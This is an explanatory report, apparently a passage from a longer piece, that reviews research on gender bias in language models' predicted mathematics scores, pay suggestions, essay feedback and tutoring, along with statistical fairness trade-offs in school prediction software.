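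Bai and colleagues found that when a question lacked the information needed to answer it, such as which of two people had not worked hard enough, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98 percent of the time. It also overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. But when they asked it to assign a wedding workshop and a management workshop to a couple named Julia and Ben, it tended to give Ben the management workshop.

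*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and six other models and found a similar contrast for transgender people. None of the models showed bias when asked openly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". The paper also cites earlier evidence that reducing open bias can strengthen implicit bias.

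However, training that only hid a bias would not explain the results for students, because it would make girls' and boys' predicted scores equal, and girls' are higher. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* speculates that models may overcompensate when a question risks a biased answer. Its researchers came up with this explanation after seeing their results, because they had expected models to favour men in hiring. Sorokovikova and colleagues similarly suspect that faulty training makes models mark women's answers more leniently.

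It is also unclear why overcompensation would affect scores but not pay. People who rate responses can easily spot a claim that women are less competent. But unless they see the responses for both a girl and a boy, they cannot tell that the girl is offered less pay ($19.90 rather than $20.10) or predicted a higher score (86.7 rather than 84.7). Training would therefore have to teach the model a general tendency to judge women favourably that carries over to scores but not to pay.

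Sorokovikova and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons of salary advice, but in only 5 of 720 comparisons when models took a knowledge test in the role of different kinds of people. But the salary tests repeated the same prompt 30 times, and when a model gives nearly the same figure each time, even a very small gap can be significant. These counts may therefore overstate how much more biased the salary advice was.

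Asking a model to compare people can also reveal bias that separate questions miss. GPT-4 agreed 91 percent of the time that a female student should study science, and always agreed that she should study humanities. Yet when Bai and colleagues made it divide the two subjects between a woman and a man, it tended to give science to the man. They suggest that training may contribute, because it often relies on people choosing the better of two responses.

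The results for students are harder to interpret if a prompt listed girls and boys together, because the model's answers may partly reflect a comparison between them. Asking about one student at a time would show whether the gaps depend on listing them together.

### "Predict" and "suggest"

When asked to suggest pay for a girl, a model may instead predict what girls earn. Its low suggestion would then be an estimate of actual pay rather than a recommendation.

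Existing results give this explanation little support. In the 2023 study by Salinas, Shah and colleagues, GPT-3.5 estimated nearly equal average pay for women and men, but in Geiger and colleagues' study, its advice to graduates favoured men. However, an estimate of a job's average pay is not a prediction of what a particular woman will earn, and the two studies used different prompts.

A fairer test would change only the request and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Researchers could ask a model to predict what Emma will earn as a research assistant, and separately to suggest what she should earn. They could also ask it to predict her mathematics mark, and separately to suggest what mark to give her. If the gender gap depends only on whether the question is about marks or pay, then it doesn't matter whether the model is asked to predict or suggest. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo used only "predicted"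 for scores and "suggest" for pay, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the request from the effect of the topic.

### Age, class and frequency

Girls' and boys' names may differ in more than gender. Bhetwal and colleagues used their fill-in-the-blank task to compare names popular in the 1980s with names from the 2010s. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing an older name were 0.9 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing a newer one. In one of the five models, the name's age affected the choice more than its gender did.

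The effect of age also depended on the sentence. One model, Mistral 7B, was more likely to choose an older name for a director who manages ten teams. If the boys' names in a pay experiment sound older, a model might suggest higher pay for them because it associates older names with experience. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo do not report whether their girls' and boys' names sounded equally old.

Names can also signal social class. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo cite a study of 600 last names in which the names of prominent families influenced how wealthy and intelligent a model judged people to be. In their own experiment, girls and boys had the same last names, so last names cannot explain the gender gaps, but the girls' and boys' first names could still signal different classes.

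A name's frequency can also matter, partly because models are more likely to split rare names into several tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei paired 200 names that are single tokens in three models with 200 names that the models split into two or three tokens. The names in each pair were about equally common and were associated with the same gender and ethnicity.

Nayeem and Rafiei measured how likely the models were, midway through their processing, to describe the person with words such as "excellent" or "lacking". The results for competence in a job and promise for a fellowship differed systematically between names kept as a single token and names split into several. Nayeem and Rafiei do not conclude that the splitting caused this difference, since the names may also have differed in how often they appeared in the training text. Bhetwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of tokens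 had little effect on which name a model chose.

None of these traits easily explains why a model would rate girls higher but suggest paying them less. A trait that makes a person seem more impressive overall should raise both the rating and the suggested pay, as ethnicity appears to do. The trait would also have to differ between girls and boys in the same way in all five ethnic groups, which have different first names.

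Studies that stated gender without using names provide stronger evidence against this explanation. Born and colleagues' first experiment did this and still found a pay gap, and Sorokovikova and colleagues found both lenient marking and lower salary advice for women this way. Other traits of names may change the size of the gaps, but models can produce the same combination without names.

### Putting the score and the pay together

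The most direct experiment would give the model a student's mathematics grade and then ask for suggested pay. Suppose Emma and Jack both have an 85. If the model normally assumes a higher score for Emma and raises her pay a little for it, stating equal grades would remove that advantage and the pay gap should widen. It would grow from 28 to about 72 cents, based on the line through the ethnic groups' averages. If the model relies on gender only because it has no better information, the gap should shrink.

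Related experiments give mixed evidence. When Salinas and colleagues included a candidate's previous salary in the prompt, most of the gap disappeared, though a previous salary is a much more direct guide to pay than a grade is. A favourable judgement in the prompt does not always remove the gap. Most models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* offered women less even when the manager was keen to hire them.

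Researchers could also ask for the score and the pay in one prompt, and vary which comes first. The second answer would then depend on the first. If the pay gap closed when the score came first, the mismatch would be largely a result of asking for the two separately. If the gap remained, the model would be suggesting lower pay for girls even after giving them higher scores.

Bai and colleagues used a combined prompt for a different purpose, asking GPT-4 to sort words and then make a decision about two people. Each 1-point increase in the bias score for the words multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If half the decisions would otherwise be stereotyped, that increase raises the share to 73 percent. Two answers in the same response can therefore be related, but this experiment compared one stereotype with another and did not compare judgements of ability with pay.

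Asking the model to check its own answers is less reliable. GPT-4 largely failed to detect the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to review its decisions. But in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately identified the bias in its word associations when asked how it might be wrong. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) turns this into a general method that measures a model's implicit bias and then asks the same model to reflect on it. This could show whether a model criticises its own pay suggestions, but not what produced them.

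### Before and after training

Researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training against bias to test whether that training causes the contrast. Born and colleagues recommend such comparisons because their own experiments cannot show whether the pay gap comes from the original training text, the later training, the company's standing instructions to the model or the way the software picks each token.

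A model that has learned only from text does not reliably follow instructions, so researchers could instead give it an unfinished sentence, such as "Emma's final mark in mathematics was", and calculate the average predicted mark from the probabilities of all possible numbers. They could do the same for pay and repeat both measurements after each stage of training. This would also avoid Llama 3.2's refusals to predict school scores.

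If training against bias explains the results, models should suggest lower pay for girls before that training, and girls' lead in predicted scores should appear or grow during it. If models are instead repeating real patterns or stereotypes, both gaps should be present from the start. An internal measure of gender classified names more accurately in OLMo-7B, which had not been trained as an assistant, than in the other three models An and colleagues tested. Models can therefore connect names with gender before any training against bias, but this doesn't show when they begin to predict higher scores for girls.

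## What happens when the model sees a student's work

Teachers will normally give a language model more than a student's name, such as an answer to mark, an essay to comment on or a record of earlier results to judge. If GPT-4o-mini predicts higher scores for girls only because it has no better information, the name should matter less once the prompt includes the student's work.

How much less depends on the task. Suppose a model uses one test result to estimate how good a student is at mathematics, and makes the best possible use of both the result and the student's gender. For a girl and a boy with the same result, its estimates should differ by

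(1 − r) × G,

where G is the gap it would predict from names alone. The reliability r is the share of the variation in test results that reflects real differences between students rather than luck. With GPT-4o-mini's lead of 1.4 points for girls and a reliability of 0.8, a gap of about 0.3 points would remain. Marking is different, because a mark should depend only on the work itself. The student's gender should then make no difference at all.

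A model can also treat two students differently while giving them the same mark. It may praise one more, show that student more of the solution or set them easier tasks. Researchers have tested the effect of a student's gender on essay comments and help from mathematics tutors more thoroughly than its effect on marks for written mathematics.

### Marking mathematics

The experiment by Sorokovikova and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a student's gender affects the marks a model gives. The models marked women's answers more leniently, but the answers were multiple choice, so there was no working to judge, and mathematics was only one of many subjects.

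Studies of written solutions have varied the student's social class or writing style rather than gender, so they cannot show whether girls would get higher marks. They do show whether a model still judges only the mathematics when something irrelevant changes.

*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, compared two versions of the same mathematics work, each with four of six answers correct. In one version the family shopped at Whole Foods, an expensive grocery chain, and in the other at Dollar General, a discount chain. Eight models marked each version 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the Dollar General version 10.2 percentage points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2.1 points lower. GPT-4o mini scored it 1.0 point higher, a difference that was not significant.

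The other five models showed no difference only because they gave both versions full marks, when the correct mark was 67 percent. Students marked this way would not find out what they got wrong.

The gaps in the other models are also hard to interpret. Marking the same two texts 30 times shows how consistently a model marks them, but any small difference between the texts could explain the gap. In the paper's printed example, the correct answer is $23.03, and the Dollar General version ends with "$23.0". If the text given to the models had the same slip, a strict marker had a reason to deduct points.

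In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) used more questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote good answers in three ways: with grammar mistakes, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, then marked every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore style.

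Essays lost between 0.3 and 1.9 points, and all six differences were significant. In mathematics, only one of six was significant, a loss of 0.4 points when Qwen marked answers with non-native phrasing. This suggests that irrelevant features of an answer affect models' marks less when it is clearly right or wrong. However, both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, and their marks had practically no correlation with human marks. The answers were all fairly good, so there were few mistakes to find. A better test of whether gender affects marks would use partly correct solutions, where the marker has to decide how much credit to give.

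### Checking a model's assessment against a real test

An experiment by UPchieve, a non-profit that gives American students one-to-one tutoring, shows how to check a model's judgement of real students. For *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, UPchieve gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus transcripts of 66 mathematics tutoring sessions and had them estimate each student's score on a standardised test taken within a week of the session. It then compared the models' errors across racial groups. Researchers could do the same for gender by subtracting boys' average error from girls', much as Lavy and Terrier compared teachers' marks with anonymous ones. A real gap in test scores would then not count as bias.

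UPchieve found no significant difference between racial groups, but its test statistics imply that the main comparisons included only about 46 cases across five groups, so UPchieve could have missed even a large bias. A study would need roughly 930 girls and 930 boys to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, the size of girls' lead in mathematics grades.

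When students said they were bad at mathematics, the models' written explanations tended to treat this as true, whether or not it was. The explanations also included comments on engagement and professionalism, although the prompt told the models to consider only mathematics. UPchieve did not examine gender, but these two tendencies could shift estimates of girls' ability in opposite directions. Girls tend to be less confident in mathematics than boys, so a model that treats self-criticism as accurate would underrate them. A model that gives credit for engagement might overrate them, since teachers generally rate girls higher than boys for participation and effort.

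### Tutoring in mathematics

The most detailed evidence on mathematics and gender comes from tutoring. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as tutors, including GPT-5 mini and a model trained for teaching. Another language model played the student, a ninth-grader who struggles with mathematics and often asks for the answer. The researchers told each tutor that the student was female or male, and kept the question and the student model's instructions the same.

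A further model then judged five things about each of the tutor's replies:

- whether it picked up the student's mistake;
- whether it gave away the answer;
- whether it broke the problem into steps;
- whether it left the student with something specific to do;
- whether it corrected mistakes gently.

Its judgements agreed well with those of three human researchers on a sample of 180 replies.

Five tutors and five measures make 25 comparisons between girls and boys in each subject. If gender had no effect, about one in 20 would still look significant by chance.

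| Subject | Significant gender differences, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 |
| Chemistry | 2 |
| Physics | 7 |

In mathematics, the only difference between girls and boys was in how often the tutor trained for teaching picked up their mistakes, and a single difference is what one would expect from chance. The estimates are not very precise, so small effects could still exist. In physics, three of the five tutors picked up mistakes at different rates for girls and boys, so the mathematics result does not carry over to that subject.

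Zhao and colleagues also tried prompts that gave a name (Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon) instead of stating the student's gender. In mathematics, the average gender difference ranged from 0.06 to 0.11 across tutors on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 when the prompt stated the gender. These averages leave out which gender each difference favours, so random variation alone would put them above zero. With only two names for each gender, any effect might also come from a particular name rather than from gender.

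The experiment measured tutoring, not marks or learning. Its simulated student was always weak and unmotivated, so it could not show whether a tutor would treat a confident girl and a confident boy differently.

Tutors can also vary the difficulty of what they teach. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested whether models choose easier or harder explanations for different groups of students, in mathematics and other subjects. They found significant biases, but these were smallest for gender and race.

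### Feedback on essays

Studies have tested gender cues on real students' essays. The results may not apply as well to mathematics, because grading an essay leaves much more room for opinion.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models for feedback on 600 essays by eighth-graders. The prompts for each essay described the student as female, as male, or not at all. Feedback for girls used words such as "love", "appreciate" and "empathy" more often, and one model suggested an argument about "girls like us". Feedback for boys used words such as "specific", "explain" and "data" more often. Tan and colleagues conclude that girls received more praise and less constructive criticism.

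The difference was modest. When the prompt did not mention gender, the 20 words most typical of feedback for girls made up 6.1 percent of the words counted. This share was 0.6 percentage points higher when the prompt identified the student as a girl and 0.4 points lower when it identified the student as a boy, a gap of about one word in a hundred. The researchers chose these 20 words because they differed most, so most other words must have differed less. When the prompt contained only a name, the effects of gender and race were smaller and less consistent.

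Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, on a different set of 600 essays. They described the author as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school. Software converted each piece of feedback into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measured how far apart the lists were. John's and Emily's feedback differed significantly in three models:

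| Model | Difference between John's and Emily's feedback (d) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models | Not significant |

A distance shows that two pieces of feedback differ, but not which is better. The type of school changed with the student's gender, so some of the effect may come from the mention of a single-sex school.

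Du and colleagues also examined the wording of the feedback and report that GPT-4o-mini gave boys more freedom to choose how to revise. On their measure of language that offers this freedom, feedback scored 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. Emily's score was closer to John's than to Alex's, which fits poorly with the idea that the model restricts girls in particular.

Another experiment left out the student's gender and swapped gendered words inside the essays, such as "he" and "she". Changing male words to female ones altered the feedback from all six models, with an effect size (d) of nearly 0.3. The reverse change had no clear effect. These words don't necessarily reveal the writer's gender, since a boy can write an essay about his mother. Still, the result shows that leaving out a student's name does not remove every gender cue from a prompt.

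### Marks for essays

In an older study, *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained a language model called XLNet to reproduce human marks for persuasive essays, then tested it on about 10,000 others. They did not change any gender cues, and XLNet received only the essays. Girls' essays had higher human marks on average, and XLNet's marks slightly widened the gap. Among girls and boys with the same human mark, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher.

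This need not mean that the model favoured girls. Human marks are partly luck, so if girls write better essays on average, a girl's essay will tend to be slightly better than a boy's with the same mark. The formula (1 − r) × G gives the size of this effect. Two human markers agreed at a level of 0.745, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If that is the reliability of the marks, a real lead of 0.24 standard deviations for girls would be enough to produce a difference of 0.06:

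(1 − 0.745) × 0.24 = 0.06.

If the final marks combined both markers' judgements, they would be more reliable, and the lead would have to be about 0.4, close to girls' lead in school language grades. Kwako and Ormerod also acknowledge that the human marks may be biased, so their comparison cannot show which marks are fairer.

Other details about a student can change the mark for identical writing. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Melissa Warr in which ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, changed its scores in response to cues about the student's race, social class and schooling.

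### Records of earlier results

A record of marks gives a model direct evidence of what a student can do, but the student's name may still affect the model's judgment. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between a woman and a man who also differed in relevant qualifications, then chose again with the genders swapped. In decisions such as university admissions, promotions and loans, most models chose women slightly more often. Removing the field that stated gender reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, probably because the names still indicated gender.

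Removing names may not be enough to hide a student's gender from a model. *Beyond Names* (2026) studied educational recommendations in languages with grammatical gender, where the form of a word can reveal whether a student is a girl or a boy. These grammatical cues alone produced up to 76 percent of the bias that appeared with names.

A student's earlier results can also affect how a model treats new work. When Tan and colleagues told models that a student did not meet academic standards, the feedback concentrated on spelling and grammar. When they said the student exceeded the standards, the same essay received more advice on developing its ideas. This label changed the share of typical words by 6.6 percentage points, about seven times as much as gender did, although each comparison used a different list of words.

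Predicted scores could have the same effect. If a school's software predicts a low score for a student and passes it to a feedback tool, the student may get simpler advice before writing anything. Gender could then influence the feedback through the prediction, even if the feedback tool never receives the student's name or gender.

### How a prediction could affect a student

A prediction can change a student's results if a teacher believes it. A teacher who expects a student to do well may set harder work, give more help or mark more generously. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers assume boys are stronger in mathematics and expect less of girls when judging their work.

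In Terrier's study of French schools, girls gained 0.14 standard deviations relative to boys for each extra standard deviation of teacher favouritism towards them, which is about the size of boys' lead in PISA. Those teachers may also have taught girls differently, so the gain can't be attributed to expectations alone. A single predicted score on a screen would probably have a much smaller effect.

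None of these experiments on marking, tutoring and feedback measured what happened after a teacher or student received a model's answer. To test for an expectation effect, researchers could raise the model's predictions for a random group of students before teachers saw the predictions. If those students later did better than the others on an anonymously marked test, the raised predictions would be the likely cause.

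Placement is a more direct route, because a cut-off can turn a small gap into a large difference in opportunity. Suppose a school puts every student with a predicted score of at least 85 into an advanced class, and uses GPT-4o-mini's averages for White names, 86.7 for girls and 84.7 for boys. If the predictions follow a bell curve within each gender, the result depends on how widely they spread:

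| Standard deviation of predicted scores | Girls in the advanced class | Boys in the advanced class |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 71% | 46% |
| 15 points | 55% | 49% |

The average gap is 2 points in both rows. When the standard deviation is 15 points, that gap is 0.13 standard deviations, as in real mathematics grades. Predictions based on little information vary less between students, so the same 2-point gap excludes many more boys.

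Students may also see the predictions. After its experiment, UPchieve launched a feature that forecasts students' test performance and recommends topics to practise. A low forecast could discourage a student who is already unsure about mathematics. A forecast that is far too high could lead a student who believes it to mistake an ordinary result for a failure. GPT-4o-mini's predicted scores for the AMC 10, for example, are more than 50 points above what participants typically get.

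## Using gender to predict an individual student's result

A school that predicts students' results has to decide whether its predictions may depend on gender. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges an individual by the average of their group, even if the average is accurate and the person judging has no hostility to the group. Software discriminates in this sense if it predicts a higher mathematics grade for Emma than for Jack because girls' grades are higher on average.

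### Judging a student by other students' results

Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 15 points and girls' average is 2 points higher than boys', which is close to the real gap. Software that knows only a student's gender should then predict one point above the overall average for every girl and one point below it for every boy. Over many students, this makes the errors slightly smaller. But a girl's prediction improves only if her grade is more than half a point above the overall average, and in a bell curve that is true of

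Φ(0.5 / 15) = 51.3 percent

of girls. The adjustment makes the prediction worse for the other 48.7 percent, and for the same share of boys.

*Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) gives arguments for and against including them, using the example of a Black first-year student whom a model labels as at risk because more Black students dropped out in the past. That gap may come from unequal conditions that still exist, in which case using it could direct support to students who need it. But the label is also based on what other people did, and it could carry an old stigma over to new students.

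Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023), in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, add the practical objection that a warning based on gender or race gives teachers little to act on, because a school can do something about poor attendance but cannot change those traits. They recommend using such data to check whether a model is fair, but not to make predictions. Yu and colleagues prefer to include demographic data in predictions, partly because they think ignoring race can help preserve existing inequalities. That argument is harder to apply to gender in mathematics, where girls are behind on most tests but ahead in grades.

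A gender average from one country can also be wrong in another. Sideridis and Alamri (2023), in *Predicting academic achievement and student absences in high school*, analysed the results of 528,854 people who took a Saudi admission test in mathematics and three sciences. Girls scored about 7 points higher than boys, or half a standard deviation. The total score does not show the gap in mathematics alone, but software that had learned from American tests to expect lower scores from girls could easily make its predictions for Saudi students worse by using gender.

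### How much gender adds to earlier marks

Schools rarely have to predict a result from gender alone. Once the software has a student's earlier marks, the gap that remains for gender to explain is

gap in the result − ρ × gap in the earlier marks,

where both gaps are girls' average minus boys', in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the earlier marks and the result. If girls lead by 0.13 in both years' grades and the correlation is 0.8, only 0.026 remains.

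If the school has only a standardised test, on which boys lead by 0.14, and the correlation between the test and the grade is 0.64, the remaining gap is 0.13 + 0.64 × 0.14 = 0.22. Gender is more useful in this case because the gaps on the test and the grade favour opposite genders.

| Information the software already has | Remaining gap in grades, girls ahead | Reduction in the typical error if it also uses gender |
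|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Last year's grade | 0.03 | 0.02% |
| A standardised test | 0.22 | 1% |

Even in the last row, the benefit is small. Studies of real students also suggest that traits like gender add little to predictions based on good academic records, although most of these studies test gender together with other traits.

The largest is by Yu and colleagues, who used records from a US university to predict which new students would not return a year later. They trained their models on earlier intakes and tested them on the students who entered in 2018. One version used 54 features, such as school grades and first-term results. The other added gender, minority status, financial need and whether the student was the first in the family to go to college. The share of correct predictions was:

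| | With the four traits | Without them | Predicting that everyone returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online students | 75.8% | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| Students on campus | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.1% |

Neither difference between the two versions was significant, but the traits did change how the model ranked online students by risk. Women moved up the list of 6,939 students by about 50 places on average, and men moved down by 88, although men were more likely to drop out (49.5 percent, compared with 40.7 percent of women). Yu and colleagues see this as a small gain in fairness, because men received relatively lower risk scores despite dropping out more often. If the university used the list to offer help, however, it would offer less to men, who needed it more often.

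Other research is less consistent. Baker and colleagues cite one study in which including race substantially improved predictions of college grades, and others in which personal traits made no difference or made predictions worse. They suggest the effect may depend on how much other information a model has. Among companies that sell such software to American schools, PowerSchool uses demographic traits in its risk predictions, while BrightBytes and Infinite Campus do not.

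Two studies predicted students' results partly from demographic traits, but neither isolated the contribution of gender. In *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026), the best model for a university computing course combined early marks, activity on the course website and three traits, including gender. It distinguished a failing student from a passing one 74 percent of the time. Adding combinations of features, such as gender with workload, lowered this to 68 percent. The model in *Machine Learning Grade Prediction Using Students' Grades and Demographics* (2026) explained 70.5 percent of the variance in grades using academic and demographic features together.

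A purpose-built model learns from past students' results how much weight to give gender. Language models carry an extra risk because their answers may depend on a trait that has no predictive value. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested this on a very different task, predicting where a person will go next. Correct personal traits raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant. Another person's traits lowered it by 4.8 points, so the model was relying on the traits even though the correct ones barely helped.

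### Training on grades or on tests

A purpose-built model's target is the result it learns to predict. In school mathematics, whether using gender helps girls or boys depends on the target.

In a hypothetical year group, 100 girls and 100 boys compete for 40 places in an advanced mathematics class. Software ranks the students by predicted result, and the top 40 get in. The assumptions behind the numbers below are the average gaps in grades and PISA scores, a correlation of 0.64 between grades and tests, and bell curves with equal spread.

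| Information about each student | Target | Places if the software ignores gender | Places if it uses gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standardised test | End-of-year grade | 18 girls, 22 boys | 23 girls, 17 boys |
| Last year's grade | A later standardised test | 22 girls, 18 boys | 17 girls, 23 boys |

In the first row, the software has learned that girls get better grades than boys with the same test score, so it predicts a grade 0.22 standard deviations higher for a girl. In the second, it has learned that boys do better on tests than girls with the same grade, so it predicts a test score lower by about as much for a girl. Using gender makes both predictions more accurate, but it gives girls five more places in the first case and five fewer in the second.

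New York State faced a similar choice with its merit scholarships. It had awarded them on SAT scores alone, but in 1988 it gave equal weight to school grades:

| | Girls' share of Empire State Scholarships | Girls' share of Regents Scholarships |
|---|---|---|
| 1987, SAT only | 28% | 43% |
| 1988, SAT and grades | 38% | 49% |

Girls made up about 54 percent of the applicants in both years. Their average grade in 1988 was only slightly higher than boys' (85 compared with 84.4), but counting grades halved the weight of the SAT, on which boys did better. The SAT covers English as well as mathematics, so these figures do not describe mathematics alone.

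When New York went back to awarding the scholarships on SAT scores alone, ten girls and two organisations sued. In *Sharif by Salahuddin v. New York State Educ. Dept* (1989), the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered the state to stop. The scholarships were meant to reward achievement in high school, but the SAT's developers had designed it to predict college performance, and no one had shown that it measured past achievement.

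Grades also caused problems. Some schools adjusted them for course difficulty and others did not, and administrators accused each other of cheating. The state's education commissioner also feared that students would avoid hard courses to protect their averages. A model trained on grades would reproduce such differences in grading, along with any tendency of teachers to mark girls more generously.

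For an advanced class, the most relevant target is how well students do in that class. But a school has those results only for students it admitted in the past. If it admitted them by test score, it has few results for girls with excellent grades and ordinary test scores, for whom the two targets differ most.

### Three definitions of a fair prediction

Even after a school has chosen a target, it can define fairness in different ways. Three common criteria are:

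- **Same answer whatever the name.** The prediction does not change if only the student's name or gender changes.
- **Equal calibration.** Girls and boys who receive the same prediction do equally well on average. If the software only selects or rejects students, this means that the same share of selected girls and selected boys turn out to be qualified.
- **Equal error rates.** The software wrongly selects the same share of unqualified girls as of unqualified boys, and it misses the same share of qualified girls as of qualified boys.

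College admissions show how the first two can conflict. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, studied more than 223,000 students at 171 US colleges for the College Board, which runs the SAT. They predicted first-year college grades from SAT scores and high-school grades, using a formula that gave women and men with the same record the same prediction. The formula slightly underpredicted women's grades and overpredicted men's. A college could correct this by raising its predictions for women, but then the predictions would depend on gender.

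Equal calibration and equal error rates conflict whenever the base rates differ, that is, when different shares of girls and boys are qualified. Suppose 13 percent of boys and 10 percent of girls would reach the standard for an advanced class. The software finds 60 percent of the qualified students of each gender, and 60 percent of the students it selects are qualified. For 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls, this gives:

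| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 130 | 100 |
| Selected | 130 | 100 |
| Selected and qualified | 78 | 60 |
| Selected but unqualified | 52 | 40 |
| All unqualified students | 870 | 900 |
| Share of unqualified students wrongly selected | 6.0% | 4.4% |

An unqualified boy is about a third more likely than an unqualified girl to get a place. The software can't avoid this by adjusting its cut-offs while keeping both 60 percent figures. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the reason from a formula that is equivalent to

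share wrongly selected = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s.

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of selected students who are qualified, and s is the share of qualified students whom the software finds. If v and s are the same for both groups, the results differ only because p differs. The result for boys is (0.13 / 0.87) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 6.0 percent, and for girls it is (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 4.4 percent.

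The school could equalise the errors by selecting 14 more unqualified girls. Then 60 of the 114 selected girls (53 percent) would be qualified, compared with 60 percent of the selected boys. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the software never selects an unqualified student. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached the same conclusion independently in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

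Both papers grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. Chouldechova found that its scores were about equally well calibrated for Black and White defendants. But among those who did not reoffend, it had labelled 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of White defendants as high-risk. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. In mathematics, base rates usually differ less between girls and boys, so the conflict between calibration and equal error rates is milder. It grows among the very highest scorers, where boys can outnumber girls several times over.

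The right criterion depends on how the prediction is used. If students labelled "at risk" get extra teaching, a student labelled by mistake loses little, and it matters most that the software misses equal shares of the girls and boys who need help. If a low prediction keeps a student out of a class, girls and boys with the same record have a strong claim to the same prediction.

### Removing gender from the prediction

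The simplest remedy is to delete names and gender from the data. Predictions stay almost as accurate if the school has good records of earlier marks, but experiments with language models have shown that other details can still reveal gender. In the university records that Yu and colleagues studied, gender was the only one of the four traits that the remaining data could plausibly reveal. The link was modest, at 0.16 and 0.19 on a measure where 1 would mean perfect identification.

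A stricter method also removes the traces of group membership that remain in the other data. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculated the least accuracy that a model must lose if its predictions are to have no average gap between two groups. The increase in its mean squared error is at least

p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two groups, Δ is the gap that the best model would predict, and R² is the share of variation in group membership that the other data explain. With equal numbers of girls and boys, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations and an R² of 0.2, the cost is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.13² / 0.2 = 0.021, or about 2 percent of the variance in grades. Gender by itself accounts for only 0.4 percent. The cost is higher because the method also has to discard information that is useful for predicting mathematics results.

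The model now predictably overestimates the group that is behind, so a tutoring program might give those students exercises that are too hard, offer them too little help or let them stop practising too soon. The formula applies to any two groups, although the experiments by Hounzinhin and colleagues did not use girls and boys as the groups. The researchers argue that a prediction should describe students as they are, and that fairness should be considered when deciding who gets help.

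### Better evidence and instructions

A second mathematics result is far more useful than gender for predicting how a student will do. Westrick, Marini and Shaw (2025), in *An In-Depth Exploration of SAT Math Scores*, followed 152,829 students at 54 US colleges for the College Board. Adding SAT mathematics scores to high-school grades raised the correlation with first-year college mathematics grades by 0.10, an increase of 20 percent. This implies that the correlation rose from about 0.50 to 0.60, and the share of variance explained from about 25 to 36 percent.

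Even among students with an A+ school average, those who scored below 400 on the SAT's mathematics section averaged 1.92 in their college mathematics course, on a scale where a B is 3. Those who scored 700 or more averaged 3.53. If a school uses both grades and a test to choose students for an advanced class, the outcome also depends less on whether either measure favours girls or boys.

Marks can contain a teacher's bias, and a student's name may influence a model even when it also sees their marks. But better evidence about individual girls and boys improves predictions of their results, while adjusting those predictions by gender hardly helps.

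Teachers who use a chatbot could also tell it to ignore gender. No one appears to have tested whether this works for predicted mathematics scores, but similar instructions have not worked reliably. Models told to ignore writing style still gave informal essays lower marks, and telling models that a company valued fairness did not consistently reduce gender gaps in hiring and pay. Deleting the student's name is safer because the model then cannot use it.

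### Auditing each use

A school needs to check the results of whichever remedy it chooses. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which Prasanna Tambe and colleagues changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The 11 models they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than White men. The differences remained when the researchers reworded the prompts or left out the transcripts, but they still advise organisations to audit each use separately, because a model may behave differently with another task or population.

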